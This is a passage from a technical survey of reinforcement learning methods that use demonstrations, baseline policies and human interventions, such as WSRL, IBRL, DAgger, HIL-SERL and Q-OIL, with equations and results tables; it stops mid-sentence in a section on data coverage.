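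Pretraining the critic as well as the actor can cause a different problem. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on recorded data, so it can't test actions that the data lacks. Many offline methods deliberately give these actions low values to avoid overrating them. When the agent starts to act, it reaches unfamiliar states, and the critic's low values for these states enter the training targets for the states before them. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call the result a downward spiral. In a simulated kitchen task, unless two standard methods kept training on the old data, their success rates fell almost to zero and never recovered.

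WSRL begins with a warm-up in which the pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps, without changing, to fill the replay buffer. Ordinary reinforcement learning then starts, without the pretraining data or the deliberately low value estimates. The critic's first updates therefore use states that the policy actually visits. Filling the buffer with the same number of steps from the pretraining data worked less well, which suggests that the match with the agent's own behaviour matters. Performance still dipped at the start of training but recovered quickly.

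Zhou and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to insert a peg. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, which started from scratch with the pretraining data in its buffer, had no successes after 50 minutes. The data came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and was of mixed quality, so this experiment didn't test human demonstrations.

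### A penalty for leaving the baseline

Another way to protect a good start is to penalise the learner for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a learner $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_0$ in state $s$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when the learner often takes actions that the baseline almost never takes. In each state, the learner then maximises

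$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed Q-values, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The learner starts from the baseline's probabilities and raises them for actions with high values. Suppose the baseline takes the better of two actions only 10% of the time, and that action is worth 1 more than the other. The learner takes the better action 23% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, and over 99.9% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the baseline never takes an action, the learner can't take it at any $\alpha$ above zero.

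The penalty restrains the learner most where the reward is far away, because the differences in value between actions are smallest there. With the 90% clone in the lock and $\alpha = 1$, the first update raises the probability of the right action to 96% in the last state but only to 91% in the first. As the later steps improve, the right action in the first state gains value and its probability rises too.

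The resulting policy scores at least as well as the baseline under the critic. But an untrained critic's scores are meaningless, so the penalty requires a reasonably accurate critic. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) therefore clones the actor from demonstrations, pretrains the critic on the same data and adds the KL penalty. It also takes half of each batch from the demonstrations, as RLPD does.

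A cloned network behaves more or less arbitrarily in states unlike those in the demonstrations, and the penalty would hold the learner to that behaviour. XQCfD therefore uses a type of network whose actions become close to uniformly random in unfamiliar states. In those states the penalty only encourages the learner to keep trying different actions, while in familiar states it still preserves the demonstrated behaviour.

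Palenicek and colleagues tested XQCfD on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, most of them with 200 demonstrations. The agent lost little or none of the clone's skill when reinforcement learning began, while competing methods needed between 100,000 and a million steps to regain it on several tasks. Without the penalty, the agent lost all its skill on six of the 11 tasks. On the other five, the clones were weak, so the agent had little skill to lose and could learn from the demonstrations in the replay buffer. On two tasks where the clone succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, XQCfD was hardly better than a similar agent that used demonstrations only in the buffer.

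The right penalty strength therefore depends on how good the clone is. A strong penalty prevented the initial drop but limited later improvement on tasks with weak clones. Palenicek and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed throughout training, which they name as a limitation.

### Skills that earn nothing yet

Apart from its use with bad critics, the penalty can help the agent keep skills it can't use yet. In *Video PreTraining*, the clone had learned from videos of players smelting iron, but the agent couldn't use this skill until it had collected ore and built a furnace. Until then, smelting earned no reward, and updates that improved the agent's tree-chopping could overwrite the skill. With a KL penalty towards the clone, the agent reached a reward of 25. Without it, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. In tasks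 with many steps, the baseline therefore has to remain available after the learner's first successes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also started from a policy cloned from human games and was penalised for departing from it during reinforcement learning.

Kickstarting, by contrast, lets the penalty fade. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a new agent, the student, with the help of an existing one, the teacher. At update $k$, the student minimises

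$$\ell_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S\big), \qquad H\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S\big) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \log \pi_S(a \mid s),$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. The second term is large when the student seldom takes an action that the teacher often takes. The student does all the acting, so it gets the teacher's advice in the states that its own mistakes lead to. A person giving such advice would have to label every state the student visits, which is one reason why the teachers here were trained agents.

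Schmitt and colleagues set the schedule for $\lambda_k$ automatically. They trained several students in parallel, and weaker students periodically copied the networks and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes. With one small teacher, the best student's $\lambda_k$ fell almost to zero after 2 billion frames of play in a set of 30 3D tasks. The teacher had trained for 10 billion frames. The student matched it after about 1 billion and went on to score 43% higher than the teacher.

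The gain was largest early in training. The student needed about a seventh as many frames as a large agent trained from scratch to reach a score of 30, but two thirds as many to reach 50. With a specialist teacher for each task, a student matched the final score of the agent trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. These figures leave out the teachers' own training, so kickstarting saves time overall only if suitable teachers already exist.

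### A guide that hands over control

A baseline can also help by acting, without any change to the learner's network or loss. In Uchendu and colleagues' Jump-Start RL, a guide policy takes the first $h$ steps of each attempt and the learner takes the rest. At first, $h$ covers nearly the whole attempt. Each time the two together perform well enough, the guide hands over a little earlier, until the learner acts alone. The learner works backwards from the end, like Salimans and Chen's agent, but the guide has to reach each starting state by playing, so the method can run on a physical robot.

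Using the guide to reach a state takes more attempts than loading the state directly, because the guide can make mistakes on the way. If the lock's guide picks the right action 90% of the time, it reaches the last state in only 13.5% of attempts. Assuming that one success is enough to teach the learner each step, all 20 stages take about 130 attempts, compared with 40 if the agent can load any state. If the guide picks actions at random, they take about two million attempts, so the guide is no help.

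Uchendu and colleagues express the quality of a guide as a number $C$. If $d_h^{*}(s)$ is the probability that the best policy is in state $s$ at step $h$, and $d_h^{g}(s)$ the same probability for the guide, they require that

$$\frac{d_h^{*}(s)}{d_h^{g}(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every state and step.}$$

For the 90% guide in the lock, $C$ is about 7.4, and for the random guide it is 524,288. Without a guide, random exploration needs an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the length of the lock. For a simplified version of Jump-Start RL with a table of values, Uchendu and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner and the best policy shrinks at least as fast as

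$$\frac{C\, H^{5/2} S^{1/2} A}{T^{1/2}},$$

up to a constant factor, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the amount of experience. The experience needed thus grows only polynomially with the length of the task, provided that $C$ stays under control.

That condition is demanding. A guide that is right 90% of the time at each step has a $C$ of about 34,000 in a lock with 100 steps, because $C$ grows exponentially with the length. The theorem therefore removes the difficulty of exploration only if the guide is good enough. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms with exploration bonuses achieve polynomial bounds without a guide, but these algorithms need uncertainty estimates that are hard to obtain with neural networks.

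The condition is also more lenient in that the guide only has to reach the right states and may choose poor actions once there. This may explain the results for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a particular object from a table and received a reward only for success. The table gives success rates in percent. QT-Opt is a Q-learning method, used here with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, and AW-Opt combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

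| Demonstrations | Clone | QT-Opt | AW-Opt | QT-Opt with jump start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 29 | 44 | 54 |
| 200 | 16 | 44 | 44 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 15 | 42 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 48 | 27 | 55 | 55 |

With 20 demonstrations, the cloned policy succeeded only 5% of the time but was still a useful guide. On the easier task, where any object counted, the jump start succeeded 91% of the time with 20 demonstrations, compared with 33% for AW-Opt and 0% for QT-Opt. With 20,000 demonstrations, all the methods did about equally well on that task.

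In simulated mazes, the jump start also helped most when there was little recorded data. In one medium-sized maze, it raised a standard method's score from 16 to 82 with 100,000 recorded steps, but only from 92 to 93 with a million. But it lowered the score from 50 to 29 on the largest dataset for opening a door with a simulated hand.

Handing over at a random moment worked nearly as well as gradually moving the handover earlier, although learning was slower at first. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a jump start as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones, which fits the result for random handovers. Yin and colleagues had also found that robot arms could learn from varied starting states in no particular order.

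### A baseline with a learned correction

In residual learning, the baseline acts at every step, whereas a guide eventually stops acting. The learner adds a correction to the baseline's action. If the baseline proposes $u$ and the learner outputs $a$, the robot executes $u + a$. The corrections can start at or near zero, so the robot behaves like the baseline from the first attempt. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), which replaces the baseline with a human operator, describes the effect as biasing exploration towards the states that the baseline visits.

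*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) used this method to improve controllers that engineers had designed or that planned with a model of the task. The learned corrections consistently improved on the original controllers in six simulated manipulation tasks. Combining the controllers with corrections also solved long tasks with sparse rewards that reinforcement learning alone couldn't. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) used a policy cloned from demonstrations as the baseline and gave a reward of 1 for completing the task. The learner received the clone's proposed action and some of its learned visual features as input.

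The critic can rate either the correction or the combined action, and the choice matters if the baseline is random. For example, the baseline might propose either 0.3 or 0.5 in the same state, so a correction of 0.1 would produce either 0.4 or 0.6. A critic that receives only the state and the correction would rate both cases the same, even if their results differ. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) therefore has the critic rate the combined action.

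Residual learning works best when the baseline is nearly right, because its actions then need only small changes. It doesn't suit the lock, where the agent chooses between two discrete actions and can't add a small correction to either.

### Letting the critic choose

Imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL) lets the clone and the learner compete. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, train a clone on demonstrations and never change it afterwards. At every step, the clone proposes an action $a^{\mathrm{IL}}$ and the learner proposes $a^{\mathrm{RL}}$, and the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value. The critic's training target uses the same choice:

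$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{a^{\mathrm{IL}},\, a^{\mathrm{RL}}\}} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

Including the clone in the target matters when the clone can finish a task from some state but the learner can't yet. Ordinary actor-critic training would give that state a low value, because it estimates the return the learner would get by continuing from there. IBRL can give the state a high value, and so credit the actions that led to it. In one of the harder simulated tasks, removing the clone from the target hurt performance more than removing it from the choice of actions.

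Because the clone is a separate network, reinforcement learning can't overwrite it, and there is no penalty strength to tune. The clone can also have a different design from the learner. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a deep image network worked best for the clone but poorly for the learner.

Tests of IBRL on physical robots used rewards only for success. The hardest task was hanging a cloth on a hook, with 30 demonstrations and 30,000 training steps. The clone succeeded in 65% of 20 test attempts, IBRL in 85%, and the best competing reinforcement learning method in 35%. In a test of lifting a block from the edge of the camera's view, which the demonstrations didn't cover, the clone always failed and IBRL succeeded in 95% of attempts.

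The method depends on the critic's comparison, and the critic can wrongly favour either action. Suppose it rates the clone's action at 0.6 and the learner's better action at 0.5. If the values were stored in a table, the agent would never take the better action, so that action's value would never rise. Hu and colleagues offer a "soft" version that chooses between the actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so the agent tries both. The soft version worked better when the robot received exact positions instead of images.

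In the opposite error, the critic overrates a bad action from the learner, so it is chosen over a good one from the clone. *Solving robotics tasks with prior demonstration via exploration-efficient deep reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies this as the main cause of IBRL's failures. Its remedy rates the clone only in states from the demonstrations, where the critic's values are more reliable, and compares averages over many states. Combined with a different underlying algorithm, it did better than IBRL at opening a drawer and about as well at loading a bucket, but the experiments used only two runs per setting. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends IBRL's original rule to teams of agents.

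### Demonstrations as a guide for random exploration

All these methods need a baseline that can choose sensible actions. Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, avoid this requirement by using demonstrations to shape the random noise that the agent adds to its actions. Their method, DGN, draws each training action from

$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(s),\, \Sigma_\phi(s)\big),$$

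a bell-shaped distribution centred on the learner's own action $\mu_\theta(s)$. A separate network sets the spread $\Sigma_\phi(s)$ so as to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

If the learner would move a joint by 0.2 where the demonstrator moved it by 0.8, the best-fitting noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. The noise is smaller where the two agree, so the learner experiments most where it differs from the demonstrator. The noise is symmetrical, so in this example a movement of −0.4 is as likely as one of 0.8. With several joints, the noise stretches along the line through the two actions, which still rules out most useless combinations. A version that also shifted the centre of the noise towards the demonstrated action gave similar results.

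DGN's noise doesn't enter the learner's loss, and it fades over time or stops once half of recent attempts succeed. In the experiments, Dong and colleagues built DGN on top of RLPD, which also puts the demonstrations in every training batch, so the comparison with plain RLPD shows what the noise adds. DGN matched or beat RLPD on all seven simulated tasks with sparse rewards, and scored about twice as high on the hardest task with a robot hand.

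With a well-trained clone, IBRL did about as well as DGN. IBRL did much worse when the clone had trained for only 100 steps or when the demonstrations came from inexperienced operators who used varied strategies. Few people would stop training a clone so early, but such demonstrations are common in human data. Each result is an average of only three runs.

### Which combination learns fastest

Most of these methods can be combined, but most papers compare only a few of them. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compares many more, using simulated robot arms that push, pick up or stack cubes. It groups the methods into those that train directly on recorded data, those that pretrain the learner's networks, and those that use a baseline's actions during training. It tests each method alone and in combination with the others, and measures how quickly the success rate rises.

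The best combination simply put recorded data in half of each batch and started from a cloned policy with an untrained critic. Used alone, recorded data in the batches helped more than any form of pretraining, and the best combinations all trained directly on the data. Among the methods that used a baseline's actions, residual learning was the fastest alone, and IBRL worked best together with recorded data. Critics pretrained by offline reinforcement learning often slowed the combinations down, apparently because the agent had to correct their values first. However, some of these critics became more useful on harder tasks, so simple cloning may not always be the better choice.

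The study is only indirect evidence about sparse rewards and human guidance. All the tasks had dense rewards, which guided the arm at every step. The recorded data came from a trained reinforcement learning agent, with 5,000 to 10,000 trajectories per task, filtered to keep only those close to the agent's best performance. A person would need weeks to record that many demonstrations, and the results would be less consistent.

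These conditions may also explain why an untrained critic did so little harm. With a reward at every step and thousands of good trajectories in the buffer, a critic can learn useful values before the actor has moved far from the clone. Palenicek and colleagues tested nearly the same combination with sparse rewards and far fewer demonstrations. Their agent kept most of the clone's skill when it only had to lift a block, but lost much of it when it had to pick up a can and place it in the right bin.

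## Human interventions during training

In an intervention, a person watching the agent train takes control, steers for a while and hands control back. The person acts in the learner's place, as a baseline policy would, but only when something goes wrong. The recording contains the same items as a demonstration, but it starts from whatever state the learner had reached. A demonstration of the combination lock covers the 20 states of a perfect run, whereas an intervention shows how to continue from a state that a skilled person might never have reached. The timing of a takeover is also evidence that the agent had just done something that looked wrong.

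### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, its expected total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. The $T$ is squared because the policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. In some tasks the cost really does grow this fast, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out. Take a route of 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and a policy that is lost for good once it leaves the route. On average it gets 37 steps wrong. If the route is twice as long, it gets 114 wrong.

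The bound improves if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, including those its own mistakes lead to:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can return to the route at once, $u$ is 1, and the 100-step policy makes one mistake on average instead of 37. In the lock, however, a wrong action ends the attempt, so even the demonstrator cannot recover. There $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

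DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm Ross and his co-authors proposed, trains such a policy by letting the learner act and having an expert label each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the labels collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies meets the linear bound, up to a constant. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. In the proof, $\epsilon$ is the loss of the best policy the learner could have chosen in hindsight, so the bound is of little use if no available policy can match the expert.

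In a kart-racing game, a policy cloned from a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free.

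### What to learn from a takeover

In DAgger, the expert has to label every state while the learner keeps control. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the supervisor decide when to take over, and the policy imitates what the supervisor does while in control. HG-DAgger doesn't use the task reward, so it has no way to distinguish good corrections from clumsy ones.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which builds on RLPD and uses the task reward. It stores the person's corrections in both RLPD's demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer, while the robot's own steps go only into the replay buffer. The critic then evaluates the corrections by their results, as it would any other off-policy data.

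According to the review of intervention methods in *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF learns from the timing of interventions by treating the start of each one as a negative reward, so the corrections themselves need not be close to optimal.

A variant of the lock shows how much these readings differ. In this variant, a wrong action leads to a side room, and only one action there leads back. The agent takes nine correct steps, enters the side room and wanders for two steps. A person then leads it back to the path, and the agent opens the lock by itself.

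- HG-DAgger copies the person's one action and learns the way out of the side room.
- HIL-SERL learns from the whole attempt. The detour cost four steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the critic should eventually value the wrong turn only about 4% below the right one.
- RLIF penalises the last step before the takeover, which was the second step of wandering. The wrong turn gets some of the blame through later updates, but only while the agent would still wander after taking it.

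None of these interpretations immediately identifies the wrong turn. If the supervisor had intervened before the agent could take it, RLIF would have penalized a correct step.

### Corrections on physical robots

HIL-SERL begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises success from camera images and gives a reward of 1 when the robot finishes the task. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and his co-authors advise short, specific corrections, because repeated long interventions that end in success cause the critic to overestimate values and can make training unstable.

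The table compares HIL-SERL with a clone trained on the same amount of human data.

| Task | Training hours | Clone's success (%) | HIL-SERL's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 100 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
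| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 100 |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% success on the remaining tasks, and its attempts took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the cloned policy. One of these tasks was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Live correction was impractical there, so the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

The clone had as much human data, so the table mostly shows what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the interventions more directly by giving the same 20 demonstrations to HIL-SERL and its predecessor SERL, which has no interventions. After 8 minutes of training to insert a plug, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts and SERL in none. The result was the same after 45 minutes of learning to open a drawer.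 The object's starting position never changed, which made the tasks easier for both methods.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

Human intervention during training can prevent mistakes that are too harmful to make even once. In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block actions that would lead to a catastrophe. These decisions were then used to train a "blocker", a network that took over from the person. About four hours of human oversight were enough to prevent every catastrophe of a simple kind. More complex catastrophes became rarer but did not stop, because the agent found situations that the blocker misclassified. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore overstates the result when it summarizes the work as training "without a single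 catastrophe".

The main obstacle is human labour. If the blocker needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, the agent attempts one every 1,000 steps, and a person can watch 10 steps per second, collecting the examples takes about 28 hours. If the agent attempts one every 100,000 steps, it takes about 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Saunders et al. concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of labour in more demanding environments. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tries to reduce the oversight needed by having the agent learn a model of its environment.

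### When people step in

Experiments with real supervisors are slow, so researchers often test algorithms on simulated ones. They commonly assume that a supervisor steps in when the agent's current action is bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption against real behaviour. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The experimenters trained a reference agent for each task and scored the steps with its values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

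The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was its recent progress,

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

the change in the state's value over the last $k$ steps. People tended to step in after this value had levelled off or fallen. This was true of every participant and every task.

A simple model of this behaviour, which makes a takeover likely when progress drops below a threshold, identified 61% of the steps with human control in held-out data. A model based on single bad actions identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the steps that the progress model flagged were real interventions, so much of the timing remains unexplained. Because the best-fitting threshold was negative (−0.158 over nine steps), the model describes people who react more to a clear setback than to a pause.

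The progress model was still good enough for choosing between algorithms. Simulations using it ranked six algorithms in the same order as experiments with four real supervisors, but simulations using the older model did not. An algorithm that looks best with the wrong kind of simulated supervisor may therefore perform worse than expected with a real one.

If people react late, it may help to show them what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned movement in the air, so they could take over before an error. With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70%, compared with 44% for HG-DAgger. The method also trained the policy to prefer the correction to the rejected plan, so the improvement can't be attributed to earlier timing alone. Still, policies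 trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. Late corrections contain many recovery movements, and a policy that imitates them may make them when nothing is wrong.

### How good the corrections are

In the Q-OIL study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. After a human correction, the reference agent would have needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after its own best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than before.

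These figures may somewhat underrate the participants. $Q^*$ scores each action as if the reference agent took over afterwards, so it can undervalue the first move of a different but workable plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the finished robots both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, but often with different solutions, such as grasping an object from the other side.

Taking over a complicated robot is harder still. *ROVE* (2026) used a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which an operator controls with their own body movements. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back for a while before they made progress. When the robot was trained with HG-DAgger to imitate all these actions, it became hesitant too. On both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it did worse than before the corrections.

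This period of adjustment also matters for methods that penalise the moment of takeover. ROVE places its penalty at the end of this period. When the experimenters moved it to the start of the takeover and changed nothing else, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50%. That is only three fewer successes in 20 trials, but a plausible explanation is that, with the earlier boundary, the critic treats the operator's fumbling as part of a successful recovery.

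### A bonus that does not spread backwards

Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward on every step under human control, which encourages the agent to try the corrected behaviour. The agent then learns from the task reward whether that behaviour is worthwhile.

With a single critic, the bonus would give the agent an incentive to get stuck and be rescued, much as an agent that maximises praise has an incentive to walk in circles. If the bonus is 0.1 and a takeover lasts five steps, ordinary updates can pass the bonus back to the mistake that caused the takeover and raise the mistake's value by up to 0.49.

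Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic $Q_{\mathrm{TD}}$ never sees the bonus, and the optimistic critic $Q_{\mathrm{Opt}}$ sees it for one step only:

$$Q_{\mathrm{TD}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\mathrm{TD}}(s',a'),$$

$$Q_{\mathrm{Opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{intervention}] + \gamma\, Q_{\mathrm{TD}}(s',a').$$

The policy learns from the optimistic critic and, with a small weight, from imitating the corrections. Both updates use the task critic's value for the next state, so the mistake before a takeover receives no bonus.

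As people intervene less, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the training data, so Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bias disappears. But in a table of values, an action that only people had ever taken would keep its bonus permanently. Still, the usual bonus was only 0.025, so it could mislead the agent only when actions had nearly equal value.

Four people supervised 48 training runs, which tested six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On a physical robot arm, one person supervised three tasks. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

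The experimenters also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controls two robot arms from images and written instructions. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for an otherwise identical method without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, but the pouring test had only ten attempts per method.

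The single-critic version got steadily worse as the bonus increased, while the two-critic version stayed stable over a fiftyfold range of bonus sizes. With simulated supervisors who never failed, simple imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors.

### Other ways to use imperfect corrections

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, use human actions to mark out a region in which the robot may search. A reference policy, trained on successful human experience, proposes an action $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each state. Inside a neighbourhood of actions that people have taken, the robot follows its critic freely, with no penalty for departing from the human action. Outside it, the method sets the value of an action to

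$$B(s) - \big(c + \|a - a_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2\big),$$

where $B(s)$ is the value of the reference action and $c$ the cost of one step. Everything outside therefore looks worse than the reference, and the robot has a reason to come back. The method also stops the critic from undervaluing the reference action, and marks down the robot's last few actions before a takeover.

In *OHP-RL*, by Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), a takeover counts as a comparison. The person's action $a_p$ was better than the one the robot proposed, so the policy moves towards the first and away from the second. The strength of this push depends on the critic, which compares $a_p$ with what the robot would do now, $\tilde a$:

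$$\beta(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The push weakens once the robot has found something better, but it never stops. If all values lie between 0 and 1, $\beta$ can't fall below 0.27.

Both papers tested HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on physical robots. The table gives final success rates in percent without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | New method |
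|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block into position | 87 | 17 | 100 (ReF-HIL) |
| Unscrewing a cap | 77 | 2 | 100 (ReF-HIL) |
| Fitting a gear | 38 | 7 | 95 (ReF-HIL) |
| Inserting a plug | 5 | 0 | 92 (ReF-HIL) |
| Routing two cables | 5 | 0 | 95 (ReF-HIL) |
| Pressing a bell | 64 | 98 | 100 (OHP-RL) |
| Pushing a ball | 26 | 36 | 70 (OHP-RL) |
| Moving a sandbag | 12 | 16 | 68 (OHP-RL) |

HIL-SERL's scores here are far below the 100% that its developers reported, probably in part because it had less time to train. Its developers usually trained it for 1 to 2.5 hours, whereas in the comparison with ReF-HIL it had the same training time as ReF-HIL, which needed 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success. Each team also ran the older methods itself, on its own robot. The new methods do seem to learn faster from the same kind of help, but the table is not evidence that HIL-SERL would fail with more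 training.

Tests of individual components support the case against strict imitation. With an imitation penalty inside ReF-HIL's neighbourhood, success at cable routing after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, though each version was run only once. The neighbourhood can itself be too restrictive, since removing it raised success at fitting the gear from 95% to 100% and halved the time taken. In a test of OHP-RL, Mo and colleagues told the supervisor to move the arm only out of danger, not towards the goal. Success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while success for a competing method that relies more on imitation fell from 66% to 30%.

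ROVE still uses imitation but selects which actions to imitate. Its critic gives extra weight to the better outcomes seen from each state, so a fumbled recovery does little to lower the value of a state from which other attempts recovered well. The policy then learns to distinguish high-advantage actions from the rest. After three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

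### One demonstration in place of a supervisor

If people's corrections are this uneven, a simple rule may do as well. Liu and colleagues' system, AutoSERL, makes its corrections by computer from a single demonstration:

1. A window slides along the demonstrated path as the attempt proceeds. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the system moves it there, unless that would take it backwards.
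2. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
3. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the system stops intervening for good.

AutoSERL and HIL-SERL both reached 50 successes in 50 attempts on all six tasks. The table shows the minutes of training each needed.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
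|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The trained policy inserted the power plug in 54 steps, while one demonstration took 99, so the robot did more than copy. The rule for stopping the corrections also mattered. When they continued throughout training on the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, perhaps because the robot came to depend on them.

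AutoSERL still needs a person to choose the recovery points and judge whether each attempt succeeded. The tasks also suit the method, since each involves one held object and one target, and the starting position was fixed in all but one experiment. Liu and colleagues say the main limitation is that a single path can't show how to recover from many different failures. *UniIntervene++* instead trains an agent to make the corrections. The agent learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains available for emergencies.

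## What decides whether demonstrations help

Demonstrations cut training from days to hours in some experiments and left the learner worse off in others. Three properties explain much of the difference. The first is coverage, the extent to which the demonstrations include the actions a good policy would take. The second is quality, or how well the demonstrator acts compared with the learner. The third is shared information, which means that the learner can observe whatever the demonstrator used to choose an action.

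### Coverage as a ratio

Let $d_h^{*}(s,a)$ be the probability that the best policy is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and $d_h^{\mu}(s,a)$ the same probability for the policy $\mu$ that produced the data. The coverage ratio $C$ is the largest value of

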